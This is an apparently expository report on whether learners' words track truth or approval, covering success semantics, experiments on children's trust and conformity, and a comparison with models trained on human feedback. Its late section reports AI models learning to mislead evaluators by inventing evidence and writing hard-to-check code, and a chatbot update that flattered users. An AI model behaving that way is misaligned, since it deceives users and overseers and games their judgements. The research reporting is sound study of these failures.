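One belief rarely leads to an action alone. A boy who is right that the biscuits are in the cupboard won't find them if he is wrong about where the cupboard is. The usual reply, in Nanay's account, treats the problem like a set of simultaneous equations. Call the belief about the biscuits *B*₁:

*B*₁, *B*₂ and *B*₃ lead to action *A*₁

*B*₁, *B*₄ and *B*₅ lead to action *A*₂

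*B*₁, *B*₆ and *B*₇ lead to action *A*₃

The content of *B*₁ is what guarantees that *A*₁ succeeds if *B*₂ and *B*₃ are true, that *A*₂ succeeds if *B*₄ and *B*₅ are true, and so on. Each of the other beliefs also appears in further equations.

But the cupboard may be locked, and the boy may have no belief about locks. Whyte proposed that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. Nanay replies that if people need this belief before they will act, it doesn't guarantee success, because people often try things they think have only a chance of working. He adds that if the belief is instead defined as whatever else would guarantee success, the theory becomes empty.

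Dokic and Engel suggested that the drinker implicitly believes the flask has no hole, because someone who succeeds in drinking from it is in a position to know this. González de Prado Salas points out that this knowledge is available only after success, while the theory has to attribute failure to a false belief. Someone who fails to drink because the flask leaks has no grounds to conclude that there was no hole.

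González de Prado Salas doesn't agree that Whyte's version is empty, since one can still compare different actions. But the comparison may never end. Suppose a cook believes that the water in a pot is boiling. Rotten pasta would spoil her dinner, but it wouldn't prevent her from using the water to set a thermometer to 100°C. Very salty water would spoil the thermometer reading but not the dinner. Extremely low air pressure would spoil both, and however many actions one compares, they may share some further obstacle. He expects this problem to be worst for animals and young children, who can act on a belief in only a few ways.

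Simon Blackburn responded by giving up the idea that truth guarantees success. He held that a word or other sign refers to a thing if, when actions based on the sign succeed, they typically do so partly because of something about that thing. González de Prado Salas objects that what explains a success depends on who is asking. For example, someone studying flight may explain how a bird caught an insect by describing the air, which the bird presumably wasn't representing.

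Nanay keeps the theory only for the mental states that directly guide movement, and claims only that success is more likely when those states are correct. To pick up an apple, a person must represent where it is, how big it is and how much it weighs. If he puts on goggles that shift everything to the left, his first throws at a basketball hoop will miss, but after several attempts he throws accurately, without needing anyone to tell him that he missed. However, a state that guides movement doesn't represent which apple he is reaching for, or even that it is an apple, so it can't supply the meaning of "apple".

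Success semantics has therefore not defined what beliefs are about, but the reply from childhood doesn't need a definition. Even when the cupboard is locked, the boy's chance of getting a biscuit depends on where the biscuits are, not on whether his mother agreed with him. The reply depends on how strongly such results affect a learner when they conflict with approval.

### Ten animals that the caregiver gets wrong

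The following calculation is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. A learner names 100 animals. Her caregiver is wrong about 10 of them and approves whenever she uses the name he would use. Each approval is worth 1 to her. Using the true name brings practical success, such as finding the animal where she expected it, which is worth *s* each time.

If she always says what is true, she gets approval 90 times and success 100 times. If she always follows her caregiver, she gets approval 100 times and success 90 times.

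Always speaking truly: 90 + 100*s*

Always following the caregiver: 100 + 90*s*

Difference: 10*s* − 10 = 10(*s* − 1)

| Value of *s* | Always speaking truly | Always following the caregiver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 145 | −5 |
| 1 | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| 2 | 290 | 280 | 10 |

Speaking truly earns more whenever success is worth more than approval. If the caregiver is wrong about *e* animals instead of 10, the difference is *e*(*s* − 1). His error rate changes the size of the difference but not which habit earns more, unless he makes no errors and the two habits tie. More accurate caregivers would therefore make a learner who follows approval wrong less often, but they wouldn't turn her into one who speaks truly.

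The first of the result's three assumptions is that the learner adopts whichever habit earns more. If she instead used each habit in proportion to what it earns, then with *s* at 2 she would speak truly about 51 per cent of the time with 10 errors and about 54 per cent with 40, so the error rate would affect what she does. A learner might also care what an animal is, whatever she gets for naming it. She could then speak truly even with *s* at 0, but it would take experiments to find out whether children discount approval in this way.

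The calculation also assumes that she can see which name is true. Suppose she relies on her own eyes and gets *k* animals wrong, all of them animals that her caregiver names correctly. She then earns (90 − *k*) + (100 − *k*)*s*. This is more than she would earn by following him only if *k* is less than 10 and

*s* > (10 + *k*) / (10 − *k*)

If the child makes five mistakes of her own, success must be worth more than three times as much as approval for her to do better by trusting her own eyes. If she makes 10 or more, as a child with poor eyesight might, following the caregiver is better whatever success is worth. His error rate now also affects which habit is better. If he were wrong about 20 animals and she about five, success would need to be worth only about 1.7 times as much as approval.

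Finally, success has to follow truth. Let a true name bring success with probability *a* and a false one with probability *b*. The average difference between the habits becomes

10[(*a* − *b*)*s* − 1]

Locked cupboards lower *a*, and lucky mistakes raise *b*. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.3, success must be worth more than twice as much as approval for speaking truly to score higher. If the two probabilities are equal, following the caregiver scores 10 more, however much success is worth. The girl with the picture book is in this position, because calling a whale a fish doesn't change the result of anything she does with the picture. Where false names work better than true ones, as false alarms do for Burge's animal, success and approval both favor the false name.

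Success can also depend on what the learner does rather than what she says. A girl might say "fish" to please her father and still expect the whale to come up for air. She would earn 100 + 100*s*, more than either of the other habits earns as long as success is worth anything. Rewards for acting well would then give her true beliefs about whales without making her say what she believes. Success affects what she says only if it depends on the word itself, as when she calls out to someone in a boat who will steer by what she tells him.

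## 1982 to the present: children who learn without approval or against it

A girl may call a whale a fish to please her father and still expect it to come up for air. Psychologists have put children in similar conflicts since at least 1982, using adults who misname things or groups that agree on something the child can see is false. If children simply went along with the others, the reply from childhood would lose its premise that children's words track truth. Other researchers have studied children who had unusually little feedback on their words, or who couldn't see what the words were about.

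### False names

In *Origins of verbal logic*, Pea (1982) describes an experiment in which children aged two to three spontaneously corrected false statements and affirmed true ones. *Preschoolers (Sometimes) Defer to the Majority in Making Simple Perceptual Judgments* (Corriveau and Harris, 2010) summarises the experiment with the example of a speaker who said "That's a cat" about a dog. At 30 and 36 months, children often answered "No", but they rarely did so when the speaker used the right name. Pea concluded that very young children know something about how language must correspond to reality. A child who had learned only to repeat approved remarks would have little reason to contradict an adult, although some of these children may have been smiled at for doing so at home.

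In 2003, Melissa Koenig and Catharine Echols reported a similar reaction in 16-month-olds. When a woman called a picture of a shoe a shoe, the infants generally turned to look at it. When she called it a cup, they tended to stare at her, and they often said the right name themselves. They did not pay the same attention to a loudspeaker that gave a false name. The infants seem to have expected a person, but not a loudspeaker, to get the name right.

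But a woman who calls a shoe a cup may only be speaking in a way the infant doesn't know. Tripp, Feldman and Idsardi (2021), in *Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning*, built a computer model around this possibility. Their simulated infant estimates how well a speaker knows the local words, partly from the group she seems to belong to, and pays more attention to speakers from knowledgeable groups. The model accounts for how the 16-month-olds looked at people and loudspeakers. An infant like this would care whether a speaker uses words as the infant's family does, without yet caring whether what the speaker says is true. One could interpret Pea's result the same way, since a two-year-old's "No" might mean "we don't call that a cat".

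Children defer to adults more easily when a picture is ambiguous. Vikram Jaswal and Ellen Markman showed two-year-olds pictures that mixed two kinds of thing, such as an animal that looked mostly like a fish but had some features of a bird. When the children judged for themselves, they said it lived in the water. If an adult called it a bird, they said it lived in a nest. In a later study by Jaswal, the two-year-olds with the largest vocabularies changed their answers most, so a poor grasp of the words can't explain the deference. Deferring was also sensible, because a child who always trusted her eyes over adults would never find out that a whale, which looks mostly like a fish, isn't one.

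### Choosing between speakers

Deferring to adults is sensible only if a child can tell good informants from bad ones. In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) introduced three- and four-year-olds to two people, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them wrongly. The two people then gave different names for an object the children had never seen. Children who had consistently identified the reliable or the unreliable speaker then accepted the reliable speaker's new names. They had to rely on the speakers' earlier accuracy because they had no other way to check the new names.

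Three-year-olds judge informants more crudely than four-year-olds. In a study by Pasquini et al. (2007), children heard two speakers, one more accurate than the other. Three-year-olds preferred the more accurate speaker only if she had made no mistakes. Four-year-olds also preferred her when she had been right 75 per cent of the time and the other speaker 25 per cent. At home, where every caregiver sometimes makes mistakes, it is hard to see how a three-year-old could reject everyone who has made one.

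The speakers in these experiments were strangers, whereas the father with the picture book is someone his daughter loves. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, came closer to his case by testing 61 children aged three, four and five with a teacher from their own preschool and an unfamiliar teacher. All three groups at first preferred the familiar teacher's names for new objects. Then half of the children watched the familiar teacher misname ordinary things while the stranger named them correctly. Afterwards the three-year-olds trusted her almost as much as before, but the four-year-olds trusted her less, and the five-year-olds less still.

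A 2020 meta-analysis by Tong, Wang and Danovitch, which pooled 51 studies of children aged three to six, found the same change with age. Children generally preferred knowledgeable informants, and they also preferred informants with attractive social qualities, such as being nice. When one informant was more knowledgeable and the other had more attractive social qualities, three-year-olds did not reliably prefer the more knowledgeable one, but four- to six-year-olds did.

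Even toddlers can sometimes withdraw trust they have already given. *Knowing How You Know*, a 2021 study of children aged about two and a half, first replicated the usual result. The children learned new words from a speaker who had named familiar objects correctly, but not from one who had named them wrongly. The researchers acknowledge that this needn't involve judging the speaker, because a child may just stop taking in what an odd speaker says. In a second experiment, they taught the new words before the children heard the speaker name familiar things rightly or wrongly. Children who then found out that she was unreliable were less likely to stand by the words they had learned from her. They could hardly have ignored her while learning those words, since they didn't yet know that anything was wrong with her.

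This is the best evidence that very young children can treat a teacher's words as evidence. The girl with the picture book would be doing something similar if she heard her father call a spoon a shoe and then wondered whether "fish" was the right word.

Children are also drawn to confident and informative speakers, much as adults are, but they discount what a speaker says when they have independent evidence that the speaker is unreliable. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, found that their 96 four- and five-year-olds preferred to believe a confident speaker over a hesitant one. When the hesitant speaker had been right before and the confident one wrong, children increasingly favoured the accurate speaker as they got older. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, had 225 children aged four to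 eleven choose between a speaker who said only things like "a dibleur is a dibleur" and another who said that a dibleur is a bird. Even four-year-olds preferred the second speaker, although only the first was certain to be right. They switched when the second speaker's claims were clearly false.

The youngest children's independent way of checking a speaker relies largely on words they already know, which they learned from other people. A speaker who calls a ball a ball passes the test by agreeing with the child's family. Selective trust is therefore a limited answer to the approval-versus-truth objection, because the child may be comparing one group of approvers with another. The objection would be weaker if children also checked speakers against things they had seen for themselves, and a few studies tested this.

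Fabrice Clément, Koenig and Harris let three- and four-year-olds note an object's colour before it went into a box. Two speakers, only one of whom had described objects correctly until then, looked inside and each named a wrong colour. Corriveau and Harris report that most children stuck to the colour they had seen. Only 11 per cent of the three-year-olds and 22 per cent of the four-year-olds switched to the colour the reliable speaker named, and almost nobody believed the unreliable one. The few who switched chose the speaker with the better record, as they would if they took her word as evidence. Her word was poor evidence here, but a child who can't look into the box again has to allow for some chance of having misremembered the colour.

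### A nod from a bystander

Those experiments included no signs of approval. Maria Fusaro and Paul Harris added them in *Children assess informant reliability using bystanders' non‐verbal cues* (2008). Four-year-olds watched a video in which one woman called an unfamiliar piece of hardware a dax and another called it a wug. Two bystanders nodded and smiled at one name and shook their heads at the other. The children tended to choose the name the bystanders had approved.

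The bystanders then left, and the two women went on disagreeing about other objects. The children still tended to side with the woman whose earlier claims had drawn nods. If they had only wanted to agree with whatever people were approving of at the moment, they would have had no approval to follow once the bystanders had left. It seems they had used the nods to judge whether the woman was a good source. But they may also have come to like her because others seemed to, and the experiment can't distinguish liking her from thinking her well informed.

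Agreement between speakers has a similar effect. In *Going With the Flow*, Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) showed three- and four-year-olds a group in which all but one person applied a new name to the same object. The children sided with the majority. After the rest of the group had left, the dissenter and one member of the majority disagreed about other names, and the children preferred the member of the majority.

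Bystanders can also persuade some children of things they have reason to reject. In an earlier study by Fusaro, an experimenter told three- and four-year-olds that fish live in water, or that fish live in trees, while a bystander silently showed approval or disapproval. Most children didn't believe the silly claims, but 37 per cent accepted them when the bystander approved. Perhaps some of these children thought the adults were playing, since many games with preschoolers begin with a silly statement.

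### Three women and a short line

The American psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that adults will sometimes agree with a group even when they can see that it is wrong. He asked participants to compare the lengths of lines after several people working for him had all given the same wrong answer. The participants gave that answer too on about a third of these trials.

Corriveau and Harris adapted this for 40 children in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 19 of them three years old and 21 four years old. Each child first did four trials of pointing to the longest of three black lines, where the other two were 10 and 20 per cent shorter, and every child was right each time. The child then saw a film in which three women all pointed to the same shorter line, and the experimenter asked which line the child thought was big. The three-year-olds chose the women's line on 21 per cent of trials and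 the four-year-olds on 19 per cent, and no child chose the other shorter line. Of the 40 children, 27 were right every time, and children followed the women less often on later trials.

The second experiment, with 20 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds in Buffalo, added a practical problem. After each answer, the experimenter brought out the strips from the film and a toy rabbit on one side of a river. The rabbit needed a bridge to fetch the child the better of two stickers, and only the longest strip would reach across. This time the children's answers matched the women's more often, on 29 per cent of trials at three and 23 per cent at four, and 22 of the 40 children gave the women's answer at least once. Yet in all 160 bridge choices, the children used the longest strip rather than the one the women had picked.

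The children who deferred had therefore not come to see the short line as long. Corriveau and Harris call their answers "respectful deference". In the invented calculation about a caregiver who misnames ten animals, the learner who did best told the caregiver what he wanted to hear but acted on what was true. Some of the children who deferred also did both, within a minute.

However, the practical problem wasn't the only difference between the two questions. The children compared real strips instead of lines in a film, they could see the gap that a strip had to span, and the women had not advised anybody about bridges. The children also chose well from the beginning and didn't try out their bridges until the end of the experiment, so no failed bridge could have taught them to distrust the women. The result shows that children can agree with a falsehood without using it in their plans, but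 not that practical failure corrects what they say.

The deference seems to depend on upbringing. When Corriveau and Harris combined both experiments, the 28 Asian American children followed the women significantly more often than the 50 white children. In their discussion they report rates of 40 per cent of trials for the Asian American children and 18 per cent for the white children, although the counts they list for the Asian American children come to about 31 per cent. The two groups did not differ on the bridge task. Corriveau and Harris suggest that some families encourage more agreement with adults. If so, this encouragement affects how willing a child is to contradict people, but not her judgement of length.

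### Answers that other children can't hear

Children might defer to adults because they fear punishment, so Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello tested whether children defer to other children. In *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, they tested 24 groups of four German children aged between four years two months and four years nine months. Each child sat in a booth with a picture book. The left-hand page showed a large, a middle-sized and a small animal, which the experimenter had introduced as the father, mother and baby. One of them appeared again on the right-hand page, and the children took turns saying which it was. Three of the books were identical. The fourth showed a different-sized animal on the right on 12 of the 18 trials. The child with that book always answered last, so on those 12 trials he heard the other three agree on an answer that was wrong for his book.

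These children had pointed to the correct animal 97 per cent of the time when they answered silently. On the 12 trials where the books differed, they repeated the majority's answer 37.5 per cent of the time, and 18 of the 24 did so at least once.

In a second experiment with 18 groups, each child answered aloud if a lamp was on and pointed silently, so that only the experimenter could see, if it was off. Either way, the child had heard what the others said. Where the books differed, children followed the majority in 31.5 per cent of their spoken answers but only 9.3 per cent of their silent ones.

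If the children had followed the majority because they took its answer as evidence about the picture, it should have influenced their spoken and silent answers equally. Most of the conformity was therefore a way of getting along with the group. This partly helps and partly hurts the reply from childhood, because the other children's agreement did little to change what a child believed was in his book but did change what he said about it. The percentages imply that about ten of the 108 silent answers matched the majority's error and about five were wrong in some other way, so any effect on what the children believed was small.

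The children's situation was odder than that of Asch's subjects, because each child had his own book. In the second experiment, only 4 of the 13 children whose response was clear on the video said afterwards that they had noticed a difference. A child who assumed that everyone had the same picture had good reason to be puzzled when three others disagreed with him, but to his credit he usually pointed to what he saw.

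### Stickers under the wrong cup

The bridge suggests that children rely on their own judgement when something is at stake, but they do so less reliably when they can't see the answer for themselves. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an experimenter misled 32 three-year-olds about which of two cups hid a sticker, over eight trials each. She told some of them that it was under the empty cup, and for the others she silently placed an arrow on that cup. At first all the children looked in the wrong place. Those who had seen the arrow soon learned to look under the other cup, but those who had been told kept looking under the empty one. In a second study, children who could see her as she spoke were more likely to be misled than those who only heard her voice.

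This is hard to reconcile with the view that practical success makes children independent of what other people tell them. Children lost a sticker with each false statement and found this out within seconds. Three-year-olds can learn from such losses, as the children with the arrow did, but they learned more slowly when a visible person spoke.

*Epistemology for Beginners* (2015) groups this with other weaknesses at the same age. Three-year-olds may keep trusting someone who has misled them, for up to ten trials in a row, and when an experimenter asks them to repeat a false statement word for word, they tend to correct it as though the speaker had told the truth. They become proficient at handling false statements at about four or five. The girl who says "No" to "That's a cat" at two and a half may therefore still be unable to disbelieve a liar about something hidden a year later. She can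 check the statement about the cat against the dog in front of her, but she has to disbelieve the liar before she has seen anything that contradicts the lie.

Children sometimes abandon a method that has worked for them after seeing their peers use another. In *Children Conform to the Behavior of Peers*, Haun, Rekers and Tomasello (2014) let two-year-olds, chimpanzees and orangutans each find a way of solving a problem, then showed them several peers solving it differently. The children switched to the new way in about half of cases, while the apes almost never did. Children switched much more when the peers were still watching. They may also have thought that the other way worked just as well, so copying it needn't have been a mistake. The apes were guided more by what had worked for them, but that doesn't make them better placed than children to learn words.

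### Gestures that nobody taught

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow began studying deaf children who couldn't hear enough to learn speech in the usual way and whose hearing parents had not exposed them to a sign language. The children made up their own gestures to communicate, which researchers call homesign. A child might point at a jar and twist his hand to ask somebody to open it. The children also combined gestures in a fairly consistent order, for example pointing to food before making a gesture for eating. One boy, called David, shook his head as part of a longer message to deny or refuse something.

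Skinner's adults say "Right!" when the learner produces the community's word, but here nobody had a correct gesture for "jar" in mind to judge the child's against. Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander also checked whether mothers had a subtler influence through their responses to strings of gestures. They found no sign that mothers approved or understood the orders their children favoured more often than other orders. In 1998 they compared four deaf children in the United States with four in Taiwan and found that the children's gestures were more similar in structure to one another's than to their own mothers'.

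Homesign shows that a child can start using symbols without anyone approving her choice of them. It shows less about how she would manage without other people, because her mother still had to look at the jar, see what the child wanted and open it. Davidson's triangle was therefore still present. The mother's response also gave the child a practical result to go by. If her mother smiled warmly but handed the jar back unopened, the gesture had failed. A twisting hand also resembles what it stands for, whereas the English word "jar" doesn't resemble a jar, and a child can learn it only from people who already use it.

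### Few words for infants

In some communities, adults rarely speak to babies. The anthropologist Bambi Schieffelin reported that Kaluli mothers in Papua New Guinea didn't treat infants as partners in conversation. In 2019, Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues reported that people in the Tsimane families they observed in Bolivia talked to children under four for less than a minute per daylight hour. In 2020, Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published a study based on daylong recordings of ten children under three in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico. People spoke directly to a child for about 3.6 minutes an hour on average, yet the children began to babble, say words and combine them at about the ages researchers expect in Western families.

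So little talk can't include much spoken approval, though a recorder misses nods and smiles. Children can also learn from speech meant for others. In 2001, Nameera Akhtar and colleagues found that two-year-olds could learn a new object's name by overhearing one adult use it to another.

But being spoken to seems to help with vocabulary. Laura Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow studied Yucatec Mayan children, who at age one heard proportionally less speech directed at them than American children did. The number of different words that adults addressed to them at age two predicted how many words they knew later, but the words they overheard did not. Once Kaluli children had spoken their first words, their mothers began to tell them exactly what to say to other people. So children in these communities can start learning to talk with little direct speech from adults, but it remains unclear how much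 they would learn with none. The Tseltal study also measured only when children reached stages of speech, not whether they used words for the right things.

### Looking with the hands

Perception was supposed to give the child evidence that doesn't depend on her teachers. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman asked how blind children understand words for sight. They focused mainly on Kelli, a girl who had been blind since soon after birth. When they told her to "look up", she kept her head still and reached up with her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children turned their faces upwards. For Kelli, looking meant exploring with her hands, and it was different from touching. Told that she could touch a table but not look at it, she only tapped it. When she was then allowed to look, she felt it all over.

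She also knew that other people had a different way of looking from hers. When someone asked her to let them see an object, she held it up for them, and she understood that a barrier could stop them from seeing her but not from hearing her. Nobody could have taught her this by approving the word "see" whenever something visible was present, because she couldn't tell when that was the case. But she could notice what people did and said after she turned an object towards them.

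Colour was harder for Kelli to learn. By about five, she knew that physical things can have colours and ideas can't, but she couldn't perceive colour herself and had to rely on others to know what colour a thing was. Still, a sighted person who told her that a red cup was green would have told her something false, and she knew enough about colours to understand how this could happen, for instance if the person hadn't looked. It would therefore be strange to say that she used "green" for whatever people approved of calling green.

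Studies of blind adults support Landau and Gleitman's general conclusion. Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2019 that people blind from birth distinguished verbs such as "peek", "stare" and "sparkle" much as sighted people did. In 2021, Judy Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults could also reason about why things have the colours they do, and whether two things of the same kind were likely to share a colour. They could apply this reasoning to objects the researchers had invented, so they had learned more than a list of approved sentences.

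Lack of sight does slow children's word learning at first. In 2024, Erin Campbell, Casillas and Elika Bergelson compared parents' reports on 40 blind children with reports on 6,574 sighted children. The blind children were on average about half a year behind in the number of words they said, though individuals varied widely. The kinds of words the two groups said were very similar.

Blind learners are a good reason to reject the demand that a speaker have perceived each thing she talks about, but they don't show that she needs no perception at all. Kelli could feel tables, hear people walk away and bump into things she had been told weren't there. Her word "green" was connected with words she had learned for objects she could handle. Davidson made a similar allowance for a woman who knows squid only from a book.

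### Where people decide and where they don't

Children had good reason to follow the majority when it called a new object a dax. Other people's agreement is evidence for a name and also helps make it correct, so if everyone calls the object a dax, the child has nothing more to check. *Children's Use of Majority Information Is Influenced by Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) distinguishes such socially constructed matters from cause and effect, where children can also see for themselves whether an action works. Agreement doesn't change the length of a strip, and the children in Buffalo ignored the majority's view of length once they had a bridge to build.

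Whether "the whale is a fish" is true depends both on what people count as a fish and on facts about the whale, such as whether it has gills. A child is right to defer to her father about what counts as a fish and to look for the gills herself, and the experiments suggest that children begin to do something like this before they start school. They do it better when they can see the object being discussed, and by four or five they also weigh a speaker's past accuracy against how confident or familiar she is.

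The evidence doesn't show that children have the full truth norm, because a child can avoid bad informants without understanding that a sincere and sensible person can be wrong. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* (2025) repeats an observation by Koenig and Harris that young children may often judge the person rather than the quality of her information. A four-year-old who stops believing a woman because she once called a ball a shoe may just think she is silly.

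These experiments also differ from the father's "yes, a fish" because the adults mostly made false statements of their own or nodded at someone else's, while he approves a mistake his daughter has already made. Chapman's experimenter also accepted children's wrong words, but with only four children. A closer test would let a child name an animal wrongly, have someone she trusts agree, and then give her a task she can complete only by acting as if the name were wrong. The bridge gives reason to expect that she would act correctly. It is much less certain that she would also take back the word while her father was still smiling at it.

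## 2022 to 2025: the comparison with models trained on human feedback

A girl whose father smiles when she uses the wrong word for an animal can still see the animal, but a language model trained only on text has never seen one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds people's approval to the model's training, but it doesn't let the model see what the words refer to. Chatbots trained with RLHF came into wide use at the end of 2022, and researchers soon began to compare them directly with children.

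### Feedback that makes a learner talk like other people

Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, draw the closest parallel. They treat a model that has only learned to continue text as an idealised version of a learner who listens but never joins in, and RLHF as "idealized language feedback". They accept that the two learners differ in most other ways. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any child hears. But people also respond to a child, by nodding at what she says or asking what she meant, and the researchers think this communicative feedback may matter more than explicit correction. In their view, raters' rankings similarly bring a model's language closer to what its community expects.

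One study tested whether feedback changes a model's language by looking at subject-verb agreement. In "The dog with the cats is", the verb has to agree with "dog", but people often match it to the nearer noun and choose "are". The researchers gave nine kinds of sentence to two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. One, davinci, had been trained only to continue text, while the other, text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, had gone through RLHF. There was almost no correlation (−0.04) between the sentences that were hard for davinci and those that were hard for people. Davinci did very well on "The dog with the cats", where people did worst, and badly on "The dogs who ate the cakes", where people did well. Text-davinci-003 followed the human pattern more closely, including some characteristic human mistakes.

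This is a small result about verb agreement in models that are now several generations old, and it has nothing to do with truth. The change also can't be attributed to feedback alone, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model that had also been trained on program code. If feedback did cause the change, it moved the model towards what people say, including slips they would correct on a second look. This does little harm in grammar, because whether a sentence is grammatical depends mostly on how people talk. But a learner who came to match what people say about whales would also pick up their mistakes about whales. The analogy supports the view that approval helps a learner join a community of speakers, which is compatible with the objection that approval differs from truth.

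### A model with the function of stating facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for the missing step from approval to facts. They start from a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one castaway in place of the other. It may send sensible replies about coconuts without ever having come across one, but its messages seem to mean something only to the person who reads them. A model that has learned from text alone seems to be in the same position.

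Their answer uses a theory like Millikan's, on which a state of a system is about coconuts only if it carries information about coconuts, however long the chain of causes between them. Evolution or learning must also have given the system the function of using that information, and this history makes it possible for the system to be wrong about coconuts.

The requirement about information is easy to meet, because the people who wrote the text had picked, opened and eaten coconuts, or had heard from others who had, so what they wrote depends on what coconuts are like. The requirement about history is harder to meet. A model that learns to predict text succeeds when it guesses the next token, so the standard is internal to language. If a writer wrote "Whales are fish", a model that continues "Whales are" with "fish" has made no mistake by that standard.

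Coelho Mollo and Millière think RLHF supplies a standard of correctness outside language. Developers instruct raters to reward truthful answers, and whether an answer about whales is truthful depends on whales. On their view, training therefore gives the model the function of stating facts. If the trained model says that a whale is a fish, it fails at that function and so misrepresents the whale. They don't claim that the model understands the sentence or has any idea of truth, so it could meet their conditions without being able to treat claims as incompatible in the way Brandom's test requires.

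They also found a possible source of such standards outside RLHF. A user can put a few examples in a prompt, such as colour names paired with the numerical codes that screens use for them, and ask for the code for cyan. The right answer then depends on the colour, but this standard lasts only as long as the conversation.

In the version they published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière shift their focus from what a model writes to the internal states that produce it. Training keeps some of these states and weakens others, and they now argue that it keeps some because they carry information about the world. Their example is judges who rank the answers in each pair only by which contains more truth. They add that other aims of training, such as helpfulness, also depend on the world, because advice has to work to help somebody.

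Coelho Mollo and Millière also make a tentative case for training on prediction alone. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they explain that a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the board and affect which moves it predicts. These states connect the model to something other than approval. But a record of legal moves contains no errors, whereas people have written many false sentences about whales, and a model that predicts their writing well has to predict those too. Coelho Mollo and Millière find the case most plausible for tightly constrained subjects such as games.

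They also take up a version of Davidson's swamp creature, in which a new model starts, by chance, with exactly the same numbers inside it as a fully trained one. It would give the same answers, but on their view those answers would not be about anything, because no training had selected its states for any purpose. Whether a model's words are about whales would therefore depend on what its training selected for, and two models that answer every question alike could differ in this.

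### What an approved falsehood earns

The raters' instructions affect the model only through what the raters believe. Even a rater who ranks answers solely by their truth can only go by which one seems truer, so a rater who thinks whales are fish will reward "fish". In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026), Cojocariu bases the objection on the model's history of selection. He says this history "borrows its world-connection from human raters", unlike the close dealings with the world that theories like Millikan's describe in nature.

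Coelho Mollo and Millière answer in a footnote that the system's accuracy doesn't matter as long as the system has the right function. A prey animal's alarm, like the monkeys' eagle call, can be false most of the time and still represent a predator. Likewise, a model can say many false things and still have the function of saying true ones.

This is correct about alarms, but it doesn't settle which function RLHF gives a model. A prey animal gains nothing from a false alarm, but in RLHF a false answer that raters approve gets exactly as much reward as a true one. Philosophers often discuss a frog that shoots out its tongue at small dark moving things, which are sometimes specks of dirt. The frog's tongue is for catching flies because flies fed the frog's ancestors and dirt never did. If dirt had fed them whenever it looked enough like a fly, as RLHF rewards falsehoods that raters approve,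 there would be little reason to say that the tongue was for catching flies.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could give a better reply. Suppose that raters make many mistakes but rarely the same ones. One thinks that whales are fish, another that Lyon is the capital of France. The model has no information about which rater will judge an answer, so it does best by giving the answer that most of them will approve, which is the true one. Truth is then what the approvals have in common, and it best explains why training kept the states it did. Quine's objective pull works in the same way, because viewers who see a tile from different angles agree only about the tile.

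The reply fails where raters' mistakes are predictable. If most raters share a false belief, or prefer a confident tone on any subject, a model can get more reward by repeating that belief or sounding confident. RLHF might therefore give a model the function of stating facts about capital cities, but something closer to the function of matching opinion about diet or history. In the published version, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that their argument applies at least where the training stressed accuracy. That limit is sensible, but raters who try to reward accuracy can still reward a false belief they share.

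### When persuasion pays better than accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured what happens when people's mistakes in judging a model's work are predictable. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a working program. After training with rewards meant to match human approval, the models were more convincing but no more correct. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent evidence for its answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple checks that somebody in a hurry would try.

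These models were small for their time, and a laboratory can give its raters more than ten minutes. But a much larger model also went wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and within days began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Users are poorly placed to rate answers for truth, since they often ask questions because they don't know the answers.

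Flattery remained common after OpenAI withdrew that update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, and that participants rated the flattering answers as better. The study concerned personal advice, where the true answer is often unclear, so it is stronger evidence that models favour agreement than that they favour falsehood. Developers have since had good reason to test models for flattery before release, and they no longer rely on approval alone. But people's judgements are still part of fine-tuning, which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) wrote had become increasingly central to what models can do.

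The experiments support the objection's claim about the direction of correction, but they don't prove that the models' words are grounded in approval. A fisherman who exaggerates his catch is still talking about fish, and a model that invents evidence about a passage may still be saying something false about the passage.

### Uranium, and bats in the window

The uranium example addresses another worry, that a model has had no direct contact with the things it writes about. Most people have learned about uranium through a chain of testimony, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see a model as one more link in that chain.

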